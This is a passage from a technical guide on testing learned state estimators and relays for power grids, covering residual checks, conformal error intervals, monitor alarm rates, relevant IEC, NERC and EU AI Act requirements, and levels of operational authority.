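3. Calculate the learned estimate $\hat{x}$ and the residual $r = z - h(\hat{x})$.
4. If the checks pass, publish the estimate with an error interval. If the inputs are only slightly unfamiliar, widen the interval by a factor chosen on validation data.
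5. If the inputs are very unfamiliar or the residual is too large, withhold the estimate and use the fallback.

The second step has to consider combinations of readings. For example, two voltmeters on one bus may read 0.95 and 1.05 p.u., values that are each common in the training data but never occur together. The monitor should also flag unusual readings without silently replacing them with values from similar training examples, because the replacement could hide a real fault.

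For the residual, take the earlier example of two voltmeters that read 1.01 and 0.98 p.u., with standard deviations of 0.01 and 0.02. If the learned estimate is 1.03, then

$$J = \left(\frac{1.01-1.03}{0.01}\right)^2 + \left(\frac{0.98-1.03}{0.02}\right)^2 = 10.25 .$$

WLS reached 1.8 on the same readings, so the readings agree with each other and the fault lies in the learned estimate. The usual chi-squared threshold is derived for an estimate that minimises $J$, which a learned estimate does not, so the tester should set the threshold using validation events. A small residual is evidence of accuracy only at buses whose voltages affect the measurements.

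During a fault, a check based on the residual can reject a correct estimate, because the fault violates some of the normal network equations. A monitor that enforces zero load at a bus without customers could therefore withhold the estimate when it is needed. The monitor should treat the mismatch as a sign of a fault, and decide whether to withhold the estimate using equations that remain valid during the fault.

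WLS is a suitable fallback in normal operation, but it uses the same incomplete equations during a fault. A conventional relay should handle tripping, and it must already be running because there is no time to start it within 50 milliseconds. An operator's display can show the last good estimate with its age. A fallback will fail along with the learned estimator if both rely on the same wrong line list or failed voltage transformer.

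### Conformal intervals

Conformal prediction turns past errors into an error interval without assuming that they follow a normal distribution. The tester runs the finished estimator on $M$ calibration faults that played no part in training and records the largest error in each, $E_1, \dots, E_M$. The interval's half-width $q$ is the error at position

$$k = \left\lceil (M+1)(1-\alpha) \right\rceil$$

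when the errors are sorted from smallest to largest. The brackets mean rounding up. For a 95% interval, $\alpha$ is 0.05, so 99 calibration faults give the 95th smallest error. With fewer than 19 faults, $k$ is larger than $M$ and there is no finite interval.

If the calibration faults and the next fault are exchangeable, the next fault's error is then at most $q$ with probability at least $1-\alpha$. Exchangeable means that their joint probability is the same in any order, so the new fault's error is equally likely to have any rank among the $M+1$ errors. Independent draws from one distribution are exchangeable.

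*Control Barrier--Value Functions under Partial Observability* (2026) applies the method to a state estimator by calibrating on whole simulated runs. This allows errors within a run to depend on one another, as they do within a fault. The calibration requires the true states, so for a grid it will usually rely on simulation. If real faults differ from simulated ones, the guarantee does not apply to them.

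A new fault type breaks exchangeability. Suppose all 99 calibration faults are single-phase and $q$ is 0.01 p.u. If three-phase faults always produce an error of 0.05 p.u., the interval will never contain the true voltage for those faults, despite its 95% label. *Conformal prediction beyond exchangeability* (2022) shows the coverage of ordinary conformal intervals falling far below its 90% target over a long stretch of real data that drifted. The modified method it proposes stayed near the target on the same data, but a method that adapts to gradual drift has little relevant data when a new kind of fault first occurs.

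Even with exchangeable data, the guarantee is an average over all faults, which *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) calls marginal coverage. If 4% of faults are three-phase, intervals that miss all of them but cover 99% of the others still achieve 95% coverage overall. Calibrating separately for each fault type helps if the system can identify the type reliably and each type has enough calibration faults. The guarantee also averages over possible calibration sets. With 99 calibration faults, the coverage from a particular set typically differs from 95% by about two percentage points.

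### Testing the monitor

A monitor needs its own test on faults that nobody used to train the estimator, set the thresholds or calibrate the intervals. At least one fault type should be absent from all three steps. The table gives an example with 1,000 such faults.

| | Estimate within tolerance | Estimate outside tolerance |
|---|---|---|
| Monitor accepts | 855 | 10 |
| Monitor raises an alarm | 95 | 40 |

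The false-alarm rate is 95 out of 950, or 10%, and the missed-alarm rate is 10 out of 50, or 20%. The monitor reduces the share of wrong estimates from 5% overall to 1.2% among those it accepts, but it withholds 13.5% of all estimates. A test report should include all four counts, because a monitor can achieve a low share of wrong estimates by withholding nearly all of them.

Only the estimator's failures provide evidence about missed alarms. If the monitor misses 10 of 50 failures, the 95% upper bound on its missed-alarm rate is about 32%. A better estimator makes the monitor harder to test because it fails less often. If the estimator fails on only 10 of the 1,000 faults and the monitor catches all 10, the bound is still 26%. An automated search can find more failures, which the tester should report separately.

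The tester should also measure the monitor's false-alarm rate during ordinary operation. At 30 estimates a second, a false-alarm rate of 0.1% produces about 2,600 false alarms a day, which operators would soon ignore. Requiring several bad estimates in a row before raising an alarm reduces that number but delays the response to a real failure. The tester should also stop the monitor and check that somebody notices, since MISO's estimator did not run for a time in 2003 after an analyst forgot to restart its trigger.

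### What standards and laws require

Protective relays undergo type tests against the IEC 60255 series before utilities install them. Oelhaf and colleagues write that learned protection has no established basis for testing or certification, though they note that IEC 60255-121, the part on distance relays, treats the onset angle as a controlled test parameter. A learned relay should pass the same tests as other relays, but a manufacturer could train it on the published test cases. The buyer should therefore also test it on faults that the manufacturer has not seen.

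The PMU standard, IEC/IEEE 60255-118-1, includes dynamic tests with slowly varying signals, frequency ramps, and sudden steps of 10% in magnitude or 10° in angle. In the one-circuit example, a fault of 0.1 p.u. changes the magnitude by 29% and the angle by 45°, so a PMU that passes these tests may still give poor phasors during a severe fault. The standard also doesn't cover estimators that use PMU data.

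In North America, NERC's enforceable reliability standards regulate tasks rather than algorithms. For example, TOP-010-1(i) requires transmission operators to have a procedure for addressing the quality of the analysis used in their real-time assessments, whatever method produces it. NERC has also published a white paper on machine learning in real-time operations, but its white papers are unenforceable guidance.

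The European Union's AI Act places duties on "high-risk" systems, which include safety components used in managing and operating electricity supply. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed these duties.

| System | Date |
|---|---|
| Listed uses, including electricity supply (Annex III) | 2 December 2027 |
| AI in products under EU safety laws (Annex I) | 2 August 2028 |
| High-risk systems already in service before those dates | Only after a significant change in design |
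| High-risk systems intended for public authorities | By 2 August 2030, even if already in service |

The regulation also narrowed the term "safety component". Under the text reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a component qualifies if it is intended to prevent or mitigate risks to health, safety or property, or if its failure would endanger them. Systems used only for convenience, efficiency or similar purposes do not qualify, unless their failure would endanger health and safety.

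A learned relay that trips lines probably qualifies as high-risk, but a state estimator is harder to classify. McCann FitzGerald's *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight* (2026), a law firm's summary of the European Commission's draft guidelines, lists a system that detects anomalies in data about load distribution or grid stability as high-risk. It excludes demand forecasting if other systems handle the core safety functions. For a system to be high-risk, its operator must also be a designated "critical entity". The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification on highrisk AI general principles* (2026) are not binding, and they predate the final text of the July regulation, so later versions may differ.

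The Act requires high-risk systems to be suitably accurate and robust, but it sets no error limit or number of test faults for a grid estimator. It also regulates real-world trials of high-risk systems that are not yet on the market, so a manufacturer planning one should check whether the trial needs an approved plan.

### Choosing how much authority to give

The evidence a utility needs depends on what happens after a wrong estimate. ERCOT's *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* (2025) describes advisory use, in which systems give operators insights and recommendations. In supervised use, the estimator proposes a specific action and an operator or a conventional relay must confirm it. In automatic use, the estimate triggers the action. Advisory use is safer only while operators have another source for the estimate. If the existing estimator fails and operators start relying on the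 learned one, the utility should apply the requirements in the supervised column.

No standard sets the requirements in this table. They are a proposal based on the strengths and limits of each method.

| | Advisory | Supervised | Automatic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Example | Suggesting where a crew should look | Proposing to reconnect a line | Tripping a line |
| Held-out faults | Enough to support the written claim | Enough for each line and fault type, with measurement errors included | Enough for a failure limit based on the possible damage |
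| Failure search | Recommended | Required | Required, including errors shared by several instruments |
| Formal verification | Optional | Optional | Where the measurements determine the answer |
| Hardware-in-the-loop test | Only if it runs on a dedicated device | Required if a device confirms or carries out the action | Required |
| Trial operation | Several weeks | A year, to include all seasons | A year, followed by a period of supervised use |
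| Monitor | Marks unfamiliar inputs | Withholds doubtful estimates, with tested error rates | Same, with a limit on missed alarms |
| Fallback | Existing estimator stays on display | Operator decides without the estimate | Independent conventional protection, always running |
| If evidence is missing | Log the estimates without displaying them | Restrict to advisory use | Restrict to supervised use |
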